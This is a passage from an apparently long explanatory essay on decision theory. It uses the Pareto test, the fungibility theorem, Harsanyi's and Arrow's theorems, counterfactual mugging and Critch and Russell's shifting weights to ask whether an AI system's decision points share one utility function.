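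A worse reply is that the woman is really seven agents, one for each day, and that no agent has fought itself. That reply would work against every counterexample, so the claim that an agent's parts mostly don't fight would become true by definition, rather than a finding about sharks, people or AI systems. Demski's suggestion that the test can reveal whether a problem contains one agent or several carries this risk. We need some other reason to count something as a single agent before we can test whether it is in conflict with itself. A person might count as one because she has one body and one memory, and a language model because the same trained network produces both the code and the replies to customers.

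## Why a policy with no Pareto improvement acts on one utility function

The Pareto test detects waste, so a system that passes it might still have several aims and compromise between them efficiently. But an observer could not tell such a compromise from a single aim. This is because, if a system can mix its policies at random, any policy without a Pareto improvement also maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities at its decision points, and a weighted sum is itself one utility function.

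Nisan Stiennon published this result as *A fungibility theorem* and credited it to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. (Goods are fungible if one can replace another, as dollars can.) The theorem takes a finite list of utilities U₁, …, Uₙ, which in our case belong to the decision points, and a set of policies that the system can mix. This means that for any two policies π and ρ and any probability p, there is a further policy with

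Uᵢ = p·Uᵢ(π) + (1 − p)·Uᵢ(ρ) for every i.

A system with a random number generator meets this condition. Before it starts work, it picks π with probability p and otherwise picks ρ, and it then keeps to the policy it picked. If a policy is Pareto-optimal even when we count the mixtures, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and at least one above zero, such that no policy has a higher value of

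w₁·U₁ + … + wₙ·Uₙ.

If all the decision points share the same beliefs, this total is the expected value of the single utility function w₁·u₁ + … + wₙ·uₙ, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

### The proof on graph paper

With two utilities, we can draw the proof. Plot each policy as a point, with its coding utility on the horizontal axis and its support utility on the vertical one. The shared-hour example has four points: (1, 1) for keeping both hours, (4, 0) and (0, 4) for keeping one, and (3, 3) for releasing both. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, and mixtures of more than two fill in the area between them, so the possible results form a four-sided figure with the original points at its corners. The figure is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

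Now take a Pareto-optimal result P, such as (3, 3). A Pareto improvement on P would lie above it, to its right, or both. These points fill a quarter of the plane with its corner at P, and this quarter is convex too. It shares no point with the figure, since any shared point would be an achievable improvement on P. By the hyperplane separation theorem, if two convex sets share no point, we can draw a straight line with one set on each side, although both sets may touch the line. With three utilities the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions.

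The separating line supplies the weights. Every straight line consists of the points where

a·coding + b·support = c

for some numbers a, b and c. Choose the signs so that this total is at least c for every improvement on P and at most c for every achievable result. P is achievable, so its total is at most c. There are also improvements as close to P as we like, so its total can't be less than c. P therefore scores exactly c, and no achievable result scores more.

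We still have to show that neither weight is negative. If we raise P's coding utility by any amount t and leave its support utility alone, we get an improvement on P with a total of c + a·t. This must be at least c, so a can't be negative, and the same argument applies to b. Dividing a, b and c by a + b then makes the weights add up to 1 without moving the line. *Proof of fungibility theorem* gives the argument for any finite number of utilities. It also points out that a Pareto-optimal policy may not exist if the set of results isn't closed and bounded. For instance, if the system could always fix one more bug without making support worse, every policy could be improved.

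Conversely, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities has no Pareto improvement if every weight is above zero, because any such improvement would raise the sum. This can fail if a weight is zero. A system that gives weight only to coding is indifferent between (4, 0) and (4, −1), so it may choose (4, −1) even though (4, 0) is better for support and no worse for coding.

### The weights in the shared-hour example

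Let the weight on coding be w and the weight on support 1 − w. The effects of the two choices simply add up in this example, so we can look at one choice at a time. Keeping the coding hour adds 1 to the coding utility, which counts for w, and releasing it adds 3 to the support utility, which counts for 3(1 − w). A system that maximizes the weighted sum keeps the coding hour only if

w ≥ 3(1 − w), so w must be at least 3/4.

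By the same reasoning, it keeps the support hour only if

1 − w ≥ 3w, so w must be at most 1/4.

No number is both at least 3/4 and at most 1/4, so a system that keeps both hours isn't maximizing any weighted sum of the two utilities. The other three policies all have weights that fit:

| Policy | Result (coding, support) | Weights on coding that fit |
|---|---|---|
| keep both hours | (1, 1) | none |
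| keep the coding hour only | (4, 0) | 3/4 to 1 |
| keep the support hour only | (0, 4) | 0 to 1/4 |
| release both hours | (3, 3) | 1/4 to 3/4 |

Stiennon wanted to give people who don't maximize anything a reason to start. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't give them one, because it applies only to agents who already meet its conditions. If someone has circular preferences, any utility function will recommend some choices she dislikes. But if she cares about each item on a list of values and her policy is not Pareto-optimal, maximizing some weighted sum of those values would get her more of what she values without a loss on any of them. Not every weighted sum would do this. If a system at (1, 1) adopts equal weights, it moves to (3, 3) and improves on both tasks. If it adopts a weight of 0.9 on coding, it moves to (4, 0) and does worse on support.

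### Why the proof needs random mixtures

Suppose a system has only three policies, with results (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). None of them is a Pareto improvement on another. But no choice of w makes (1.5, 1.5) the best result, because it always scores 1.5 and the better of the other two always scores at least 2. The theorem fails here because the three points don't form a convex set. If the system can also toss a coin to choose between (4, 0) and (0, 4), it averages 2 on each task, so (1.5, 1.5) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

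Demski uses a similar case in an earlier essay, *Complete Class*, with results (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2). A coin toss between the first two gives each utility an average of 5.5.

The coin toss helps only on average. On any one occasion the system still ends at (4, 0) or (0, 4), so one task gets nothing. A commenter under *A fungibility theorem* gave an example where this is fatal. Suppose a person survives for about as many days as the smaller of her supplies of food and water. She can have 100 units of each, or 1,000 units of one and none of the other. Choosing at random between 1,000 of food and 1,000 of water gives her an average of 500 of each, which is a Pareto improvement on 100 of each. But she would die after about a day instead of living for about a hundred days.

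In this example, she cares about staying alive, which depends on both supplies together, rather than about her average supply of food. The theorem applies only to quantities whose expected value the chooser wants to raise, with everything else equal. In the Pareto test, each decision point's utility is a quantity of this kind, so the coding decision point's utility would already account for any aversion to uneven results. But a tester without access to these utilities may plot something easier to count, such as bugs fixed and complaints answered. The tester then can't assume that a coin toss between two policies is as good as getting their average result for certain.

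Fairness causes a related problem, since someone may want to toss a coin for the last sweet because she thinks a toss is fairer than choosing who gets it. To address this, Stiennon assumed a source of chance that none of the values depend on. This makes the proof work, but the proof then doesn't apply to people who value the toss itself.

### Possible worlds in place of decision points

The statistician Abraham Wald used the same geometry for a system that has one utility function but doesn't know what the world is like. In his complete class theorem, each axis stands for a possible world instead of a decision point, and a policy's position on that axis shows how well it would do in that world. As *Complete Class* explains, a policy is admissible if it is Pareto-optimal across the possible worlds. If there are finitely many worlds, every admissible policy is the best one under some assignment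 of probabilities to them.

Suppose a model must repair a program whose fault is in file A or file B. Editing the file with the fault is worth 4, and editing the other file is worth 0. Asking the user is worth 3 in either case, and giving up is worth 1. These are the same four points as in the shared-hour example, but w is now the probability that the fault is in A. Asking is best if w is between 1/4 and 3/4. Giving up isn't best for any value of w.

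The weights mean something different in this case. If the fault turns out to be in A in nine programs out of ten, the model has a reason to raise w, but it couldn't learn from such a count how much coding is worth compared with support. Only one of the possible worlds is real, but both tasks take place. Demski also reads the worlds as people and the weights as each person's share in a collective decision. He calls the resemblance "an amusing mathematical pun" and warns that the two kinds of weight aren't necessarily the same just because the same argument produces both.

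In either reading, the theorem guarantees only that some weights fit the policy, and these may not be the system's own. A model that is 99% sure the fault is in A but asks the user anyway passes the test, although by its own probabilities the edit is worth 3.96 and asking only 3. A system that releases both hours also passes, even if its developer cares far more about coding than support and would have preferred (4, 0).

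*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, published in April 2026, objects that the complete class theorem assumes from the start that agents have a utility function. The same objection applies to the fungibility theorem, which assumes one for every decision point. The post instead makes two assumptions about behaviour. The first is that an agent's choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries on offer. The second is that when an agent picks a successor, the odds of each outcome are the same as if it had picked one that behaves as it does.

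The proof begins with conflicting choices. Suppose an assistant publishes a report in case 1, where it could have archived it, and archives a report in case 2, where it could have published it. It must then choose a successor for a job in which the two cases are equally likely. One candidate acts as the assistant does, so the report has an even chance of being published or archived. The other always publishes. In a second job, case 1 is as likely as a case in which publishing is the only option. Here one candidate would archive in case 1, which gives the same even chance, and the other acts as the assistant does, so the report is certain to be published. Both jobs offer the same two lotteries, but the assistant would need to choose the even chance in the first job and certain publication in the second. An agent that meets both assumptions therefore can't make the original pair of choices.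 The proof uses further steps of this kind to derive a hyperplane and a utility function.

This avoids starting with utility functions, but the first assumption is strong for an AI system that works in several contexts. If the system chooses differently from the same lotteries in code review and in tutoring, its choices depend on more than the lotteries, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### The weights as exchange rates

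The ratio of two weights is the rate at which a system that maximizes the weighted sum would trade one value for another, so we can look for conflict by comparing the rates it accepts in different contexts.

Suppose a system spends 9 minutes in context A on a check that prevents one error, but in context B it skips 3-minute checks that would each prevent one error. It treats preventing an error as worth at least 9 minutes in A but at most 3 in B. If it dropped one check in A and added two in B, it would prevent one more error and save 3 minutes, which is a Pareto improvement if its objectives are to prevent errors and save time. With a weight of w on errors prevented and 1 − w on minutes saved, the choice in A requires w to be at least 9/10 and the choice in B requires it to be at most 3/4, so no single w fits both.

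*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes this argument about Robert, the hospital administrator. His options include a liver transplant that saves one life for $1,000,000 and a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000. If he pays for the transplant and refuses the machine, swapping them would save two more lives and cost $900,000 less. When no such swap is possible, we can describe him as paying a consistent price per life.

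The examples assume that Robert counts every life the same and that an error in A is as bad as an error in B. If A is a hospital's records, where an error means a wrong dose, and B is a newsletter, where an error means a misspelling, the two choices may not conflict. A single utility function fits both if it counts a wrong dose as at least three times as bad as a misspelling.

To find a conflict without assuming that the two kinds of error are equally bad, we need choices that trade them against each other in both directions. Suppose the system lets four misspellings through to prevent one wrong dose, and elsewhere lets one wrong dose through to prevent two misspellings. If it reversed both choices, it would let through two fewer misspellings and the same number of wrong doses, so it has wasted effort however much worse a wrong dose is. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about Robert, who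 values children's lives above old people's. If Robert trades one against the other at inconsistent rates, he could have saved more people in one age group without saving fewer in the other.

Trade-offs can look inconsistent even when nothing is wasted, because some options come only in large pieces. Robert might have $4,000,000 left and face one option that saves 15 lives for $5,000,000 and another that saves 8 for $4,000,000. He takes the second, at $500,000 per life, because he can't afford the first, at about $333,000 per life. Likewise, if users in context B won't wait more than two minutes for an answer, the 3-minute checks were never available, so the system's refusal of them doesn't show how much time it would spend to prevent an error. A tester therefore has to check that the system could have made the swap.

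### Different options, different weights

In the discussion under *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai objected that a system can choose a Pareto-optimal option every time without maximizing any one weighted sum. Explaining its choices from different sets of options may require different weights. Another commenter similarly argued that finding some weights for each situation is much easier than finding one set of weights for all situations, and that only the second makes the system a maximizer of one utility function.

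The shared-hour example shows that the objection is correct. At the coding task, the system can add (1, 0) by keeping the hour or (0, 3) by releasing it. At the support task, it can add (0, 1) by keeping the hour or (3, 0) by releasing it. Considered alone, neither task offers a Pareto improvement on keeping the hour. Keeping it maximizes the weighted sum if coding has a weight of at least 3/4 at the first task and at most 1/4 at the second. But keeping the hour both times gives (1, 1), which is worse for both tasks than the (3, 3) from releasing it both times.

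Stiennon replied that we should apply the theorem to the whole policy. If the system has probabilities for the situations it may face, choosing what to do in all of them is a single choice, and a policy that is Pareto-optimal for that choice has one set of weights for every situation. A procedure that needs incompatible weights in different situations is not Pareto-optimal as a whole, even though it may be in each situation. Each choice a tester observes is consistent with a range of weights, and these ranges must all have a point in common. With two utilities, if the effects of the choices add up, the tester only needs to compare the choices in pairs, because intervals that all overlap in pairs share a common point. With three utilities, she has to compare them in threes.

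Dai was not fully satisfied, because the weights can also depend on what the system expects to face. Suppose a system always tries to produce equal amounts of coding and support. On some days it can produce 4 units of coding or 1 of support, and on others 1 of coding or 4 of support. If it expects only days of the first kind, it works on coding with a probability of 1/5 and averages 0.8 units of each. The only weight on coding that fits this choice is 1/5. If it expects only days of the second kind, the only weight that fits is 4/5. If it expects one day of each kind, it can do coding on the first and support on the second, producing 4 units of each, and any weight between 1/5 and 4/5 fits.

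The system follows the same rule in all three cases, but no single weighted sum reproduces it. In each case, a weighted sum describes only the policy that the rule leads to, given what the system expects. If a tester estimates a system's exchange rate in one deployment and uses it to predict behaviour in another, the prediction may therefore fail because the mix of tasks has changed, even if the system was Pareto-optimal in both.

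Dai also doubted that the weights play any part in the decision, since a system could first find an acceptable Pareto-optimal policy and someone could then calculate the weights that fit it. Stiennon later wrote that part of their disagreement came from this point, because an agent whose policy happens to maximize a function doesn't have to calculate expected values. The theorem is about what a system does, so a system that passes the Pareto test may have any internal mechanism, including several parts that bargain with each other.

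### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, under a stronger assumption, that one set of weights is enough for every choice a group makes. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) states the theorem with three conditions: each person's preferences obey expected utility theory, the group's preferences obey it too, and the group's preferences respect the Pareto principle, which here also requires the group to be indifferent when everyone is. The group's utility function is then the sum of the individuals' utility functions, with a suitable scale chosen for each person.

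The reason is easy to see if everyone agrees about the probabilities. By the Pareto principle, the group's utility for an option depends only on each person's utility for it. Each person's utility for an even chance between two options is the average of her utilities for the two. Because the group obeys expected utility theory, its utility averages in the same way. The same holds for any other odds, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant. Rescaling each person's utility absorbs the weights, which leaves Broome's plain sum.

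A group that ranks options by the expected utility of its worst-off member violates independence. It values (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 0 each, but a coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 2, so it values the toss at 2. The group therefore prefers the toss to either of its possible results.

The fungibility theorem requires only that the chosen policy be Pareto-optimal, and it derives the overall utility function from that. This makes it more suitable than Harsanyi's theorem for deciding whether an AI system acts on one utility function or several. To apply Harsanyi's theorem to the system's decision points, we would have to assume from the start that the system as a whole has coherent preferences, which is what we want to find out.

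Harsanyi assumed that the probabilities were objective and known to everyone. Later proofs let people have their own probabilities, but as Broome explains, these proofs must first show that everyone's probabilities are the same. If people disagree about how likely an event is, no group preference can both obey expected utility theory and respect the Pareto principle. Broome sees no general reason to expect people to agree, and the probabilities a system uses at different decision points may also differ, since it learns between choices.

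## Where the Pareto test gives the wrong answer

The Pareto test can fail a system that has the same utility function at every decision point, and it can pass one whose utility functions differ. The result depends on beliefs as well as utilities, so differences in belief between decision points can change it even when the utilities are the same. A system may also miss the best policy because it reasons badly or can't coordinate its choices.

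### Waste without conflicting aims

Suppose an assistant saves a file in the morning and reads it in the afternoon, and each time it must choose between an old format, A, and a new one, B. At both decision points its utility is 1 if it chooses A twice, 2 if it chooses B twice and 0 if the formats differ. An assistant that chooses A twice fails the test, although on both occasions it would prefer to use B throughout. Like the agent with the red and green buttons, it has failed to coordinate its own choices.

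This kind of failure can last through training that adjusts one choice at a time. If the assistant tries B only in the morning or only in the afternoon, the result drops from 1 to 0, so the training would push it back to A.

A system with one coherent utility function can also fail the Pareto test through ordinary mistakes. If all its decision points share that function and the same beliefs, they rank all policies alike, so a change that is better by one ranking is better by all. The system then passes only if it follows the best available policy. A chess program whose only goal is to win fails unless it plays as well as possible. Every AI system in use makes some avoidable mistakes, so nearly all of them would fail a strict version of the test. The pattern of a system's mistakes is more informative than whether it fails, because ordinary mistakes can occur in any direction, whereas the system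 in the shared-hour example always errs in favour of the task at hand.

A tester can also change what the system believes about its other choice. If she tells the assistant in the morning that it will read the new format in the afternoon, it should switch to B. The system in the shared-hour example still keeps the coding hour if she tells it that it will release the support hour, because keeping the coding hour adds 1 to the coding utility either way. If such information doesn't change a system's choice, poor coordination is probably not the cause.

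A system that does respond may still have two aims. Suppose the morning utility is 2 if both formats are A and 1 if both are B, while the afternoon utility is 1 if both are A and 2 if both are B. Both utilities are 0 if the formats differ. At each decision point, the assistant will choose the format it expects to choose at the other, even though the two utilities favour different formats.

### Disagreement without a Pareto improvement

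In the thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov devised, a predictor who never errs tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = 4,950 dollars,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying simply costs $100.

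Suppose one decision point comes before the toss and another after the coin lands tails. Paying is better when judged from the first point and worse when judged from the second, so neither paying nor refusing is a Pareto improvement on the other, and the agent passes the test whichever policy it follows. Yet its preferences at the two points conflict, since before the toss it would choose to bind itself to pay and after tails it would choose to get out of that commitment. It values money the same way at both points, but after tails it no longer gives any weight to the case in which the coin landed heads.

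The result also depends on which decision points the tester counts. In Nesov's version, the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so it can't bind itself in advance, and paying brings "only counterfactual benefit". The only decision point therefore comes after tails. Refusing is better according to the agent's beliefs at that point, so an agent that pays fails the test.

In a symmetric version, the predictor asks the agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives it $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends with $9,900, and one that always refuses ends with nothing. Refusing fails the test in this version, because paying on both results is better according to both the agent's beliefs after heads and its beliefs after tails. But on either result, given what the agent would have done on the other, refusing saves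 it $100. This has the same structure as the shared-hour example, although the agent's only aim is money. The test therefore indicates a conflict when the agent refuses in this version but not in the original, even though the agent may be reasoning the same way in both.

The test can also detect a disagreement once the agent spends money to get around it. Nesov describes a contract under which the agent would lose $1,000 if it failed to pay the $100. Suppose the agent can sign such a contract before the toss for a fee of $50. It signs because it can't rely on its later choice, and on tails it pays because refusing has become more expensive. This policy is worth $4,900 before the toss and −$150 after tails. Paying without a contract would be worth more at both points, $4,950 and −$100, so the agent that signs fails the test.

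A policy in which one decision point overrides the others can also pass, as the (4, 0) policy does in the shared-hour example. Whether the pass is misleading depends on how the tester identified the support utility. If she infers utilities only from what the system does in each context, a system that gives up its support hour for coding has shown that it favours coding there too, and it may well have a single aim. But if the system works hard for customers whenever no coding task competes for its time, it has a separate support aim that coding overrides, and the pass is misleading.

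### The absent-minded driver

Two decision points can also share a utility function and still rank policies differently because the system holds different beliefs at each. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A man drives home along a road with two exits that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. His payoff is 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he drives past both.

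Suppose the driver must follow the same rule at both exits and can't choose at random. When he plans his trip, leaving is worth 0, since he would leave at the first exit, and driving on is worth 1, so he plans to drive on. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. That is more than 1, so he now wants to leave, even though he has learned only that he has reached an exit, which he knew would happen.

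A policy of driving on fails the Pareto test under the beliefs the driver holds on the road. If he adopts a policy of leaving, he never gets past the first exit, so he knows which exit he is at. Leaving there is worth 0 and driving past both exits is worth 1, so the policy of leaving also fails. Each policy gives him beliefs that favour the other, although his payoffs never change.

Random choice doesn't solve the problem. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

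4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. With this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. At any exit, he should therefore put a probability of 3/5 on its being the first. By those beliefs, the plan is worth 3/5 · 4/3 + 2/5 · 2 = 1.6, while driving on with probability 1/3 at both exits is worth 3/5 · 1 + 2/5 · 3 = 1.8. The best plan he could have made in advance now appears to have an improvement.

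The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that a driver at one exit controls only his choice there. He should treat his probability of driving on at the other exit as fixed at 2/3. Leaving is then worth 2/5 · 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 if he is at the first exit (probability 3/5) and 1 if he is at the second (probability 2/5), which also averages 1.6. Since the two choices are worth the same, he has no reason to abandon his plan.

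A defender of the Pareto test can't simply use this reply. The test compares whole policies, and in the shared-hour example it identifies the improvement from (1, 1) to (3, 3) only because both choices can change together. For the driver, it seems better to judge whole policies by the beliefs he had when he set out.

### Spurious unanimity

Differences in belief can even produce a Pareto improvement from which nobody need benefit. Suppose coding and support each have a budget of computing time, and each utility rises by 1 for every unit in its budget. When the system works on code, it puts an 80% probability on heavy traffic tomorrow. When it answers customers, it puts an 80% probability on light traffic. Under a new policy, the system would move 10 units from support to coding if traffic is heavy, and 10 units from coding to support if traffic is light. By its beliefs in coding tasks, the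 expected gain for coding is

0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 10 = 6.

The expected gain for support is also 6, according to the beliefs the system holds in support tasks. A system that leaves both budgets unchanged therefore fails the test.

But this bet only moves computing time from one side to the other. If the true probability of heavy traffic is p, coding gains 20p − 10 units on average and support loses the same amount. An outsider could take 5 units from each side for arranging the bet, and each side would still expect to gain 1, although together they would certainly lose 10. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, each side would lose 5 on average.

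The decision theorist Philippe Mongin called agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many products, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others value the old way of life and expect the bridge to add some convenience but change little else. Mongin argues that an international organization ready to pay for the bridge should not treat the unanimous wish as a reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

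Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose one person thinks an event is more likely than not and prefers outcome c to outcome d, while another thinks the event is less likely than not and prefers d to c. Both will prefer a bet that yields c if the event happens and d if it doesn't over the reverse bet. Mongin shows that, in Leonard Savage's standard theory of subjective probability, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people's probabilities differ somewhere and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. An AI system with different aims in two contexts is therefore likely to face such bets if its beliefs also differ between them.

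A natural repair is to count a change as an improvement only if the decision points agree on the probabilities it depends on. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed this restriction for groups of people in 2004. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) reports that a group satisfies the restricted principle exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Under the restriction, the bet on traffic no longer counts as an improvement, but the verdict on the shared-hour example doesn't change, because the results there are certain.

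Pivato and Tchouante go on to show that people can agree about the relevant probabilities and still be wrong together. Ann and Bob have the same utility function. They must choose between two acts, and the world is in one of three states:

| | State r | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first act | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Value of the second act | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Probability at the start | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
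| Probability after Ann learns that it isn't t | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Probability after Bob learns that it isn't r | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

By both Ann's and Bob's probabilities, the first act is worth 96 and the second is worth 4. They also agree that state s has a 4% chance, so even the restricted principle favours the first act. But their combined evidence rules out every state except s, in which the second act is worth 100 and the first is worth nothing.

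Suppose one decision point in an AI system has Ann's evidence and another has Bob's, and the system takes the second act because another of its processes has seen both. The system would fail the Pareto test even though it made the right choice.

Sharing the evidence would prevent this false alarm, and sometimes sharing conclusions is enough. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, say one in ten, then put it back and keep the result to themselves. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other person did too, so she answers that the total is probably odd. If both give this answer, the observer can infer that both drew white balls and the total is even. When the two hear each other's answers, they infer this too and change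 their minds.

### Weights that shift as observations come in

If a system's decision points have lasting differences in belief, the system can pass the Pareto test, but it then doesn't behave as though it were maximizing one fixed weighted sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies this for a machine that serves two people.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27. The second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour, is therefore a Pareto improvement on sharing by their own beliefs.

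No fixed weights lead the robot to this policy. If Alice's utility has weight w and Bob's has weight 1 − w, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30w, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − w). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it to Alice when w is above 2/3, gives it to Bob when w is below 1/3, and splits it when w is in between. Critch and Russell also check the two boundary values, where two of these actions tie, and find that breaking the ties by colour doesn't give both people 27 either.

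Their theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal policy does instead. It multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that the person's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed:

Alice's weight : Bob's weight = w · P_Alice(observations) : (1 − w) · P_Bob(observations).

If the weights start equal, a red cake changes their ratio to 9:1, so Alice's share of the total weight rises to 0.9 and she gets the whole cake. A green cake has the reverse effect. In this example, the robot settles the bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. The calculation looks like learning from evidence, but the weights affect whose wishes count, so the person who predicted better gets more of what she wants.

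If the two people share their beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation, so the ratio never changes. Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's fixed weights as this special case. They also allow a weight of zero, which stays zero whatever the robot observes. A policy that serves only Alice can therefore be Pareto-optimal throughout.

When the weights an agent gives its owners' goals shift, an outside observer may think its aims have changed. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built an agent that moves on a grid with two goals. One owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ground is icy, so each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world without ice, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves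 in a row it turned and went to goal 1. Eight straight successes have probability 1 under the first owner's belief and 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the second's, so they multiplied the first owner's relative weight by about six.

When Desai and colleagues put the same agent in an icy world, its first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so the weight on goal 1 immediately fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

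By the owners' original beliefs, no other policy was better for both of them. But an observer who estimated the agent's exchange rate between the two goals before and after the turn would get different answers, and might conclude that the agent had been wasting effort on conflicting aims. She could make the same mistake with a system that weights coding and support differently on Monday and Friday, if its beliefs in the two contexts disagreed and it has since seen evidence bearing on the disagreement.

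The owners may not stay content with the policy. In the world without ice, Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the second owner would still expect at each step. It stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They note that an owner who foresees this drop may want to end the cooperation. So a policy can be Pareto-optimal by the owners' initial beliefs and still leave one of them wishing to overturn it later, as in counterfactual mugging.

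The theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still does not want to revise her own. This assumption fits two companies that share a machine better than it fits two tasks of one language model. The same network handles both tasks, so its beliefs may differ between them mainly because it received different inputs. If so, the system should share those inputs between the tasks rather than bet on the difference in beliefs. Training could also have given the model different expectations in the two contexts that would remain even after sharing evidence, and shifting weights between the tasks would then be relevant.

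### What a tester can conclude

Before concluding from a failed Pareto test that a system has competing aims, a tester should give the system the same evidence in both contexts, let it choose its whole policy at once, and check whether the utilities still have different optimal policies. The optimal policies would match in the file example but differ in the shared-hour example.

If a system passes the Pareto test, some weighted sum of the utility functions being tested fits its behavior, provided that the same beliefs are used at every decision point and the policy remains Pareto-optimal when the tester allows random mixtures of policies. Passing doesn't show whether the system would give something up to bind its later choices, or whether one aim always overrides another.

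Defenders of the Pareto test can reply that it was meant to find decision points that work badly together, and that an assistant stuck with the old file format has this problem even though it has only one aim. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find waste, but the remedy depends on the cause. A note recording which format the assistant used would solve its problem. The system in the shared-hour example, however, could read a full record of its choices and still keep both hours.

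They can also combine the test with the trust relation from *Understanding Trust*, under which one decision point trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other's choice. The two checks give different results in several of the examples:

| Policy | Pareto test | Do the decision points trust each other? | Same aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the old file format twice | fails | yes | yes |
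| Keep both hours | fails | no | no |
| Keep the coding hour only | passes | support doesn't trust coding | no |
| Refuse to pay after tails | passes | the earlier point doesn't trust the later one | yes |

When the assistant uses the old format twice, changing either choice alone would make things worse, so neither decision point would modify the other. The trust relation therefore distinguishes this case of poor coordination from the conflict over the shared hours, and it detects the dictating policy and the disagreement over the coin. A lack of trust doesn't by itself show competing aims, since the agent in counterfactual mugging wants only money. A mistake can also destroy trust between decision points with the same aim, because each would correct the other's mistake.

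A more ambitious reply is to evaluate every policy by the probabilities the system had before it observed anything. The bet on traffic then no longer counts as an improvement, because no single probability makes it better for both sides. The driver's best plan passes the test, and an agent that refuses to pay after tails fails, since a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average under the original probabilities. But this makes the test updateless, meaning that it ranks policies by how good they looked before any observation. Someone who thinks an agent should act on what it now knows would reject the test's result for the coin, and Demski wanted a principle that such people could accept too. His Geometric UDT allows for both views by letting the agent be unsure whether to care about how the coin landed.

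The tester would also have to know the system's original beliefs. For a language model, these might be the probabilities it would give before it reads any prompt, but she can only learn them by prompting it, and her question may change the answer. She would have to repeat the question in several contexts to find out whether the model started from the same beliefs in each.

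## How several utilities could be weighed against each other

The Pareto standard excludes waste but doesn't settle how to divide the gains from avoiding it. In the shared-hour example, three of the four policies pass. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, deals with this problem for groups. Its results also apply to a single agent if the agent's utilities take the place of the people.

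### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

Suppose the system has a spare hour of computing time, which it can spend on more tests, on queued customer questions or on the documentation. It has three aims, and we know only how each of them ranks the options:

| Aim | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | tests | queue | documentation |
| Support | queue | documentation | tests |
| Teaching new users | documentation | tests | queue |

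Majority voting gives no answer here. Two of the three aims favour tests over the queue, two favour the queue over the documentation, and two favour the documentation over tests. The majority preference is circular, so no utility function can represent it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules also have limits. For any finite number of aims and three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if every aim ranks X above Y, the combined ranking must do so too. Second, the combined order of X and Y must depend only on how the aims order those two options (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Third, no aim may be a dictator whose strict preferences the combined ranking always follows.

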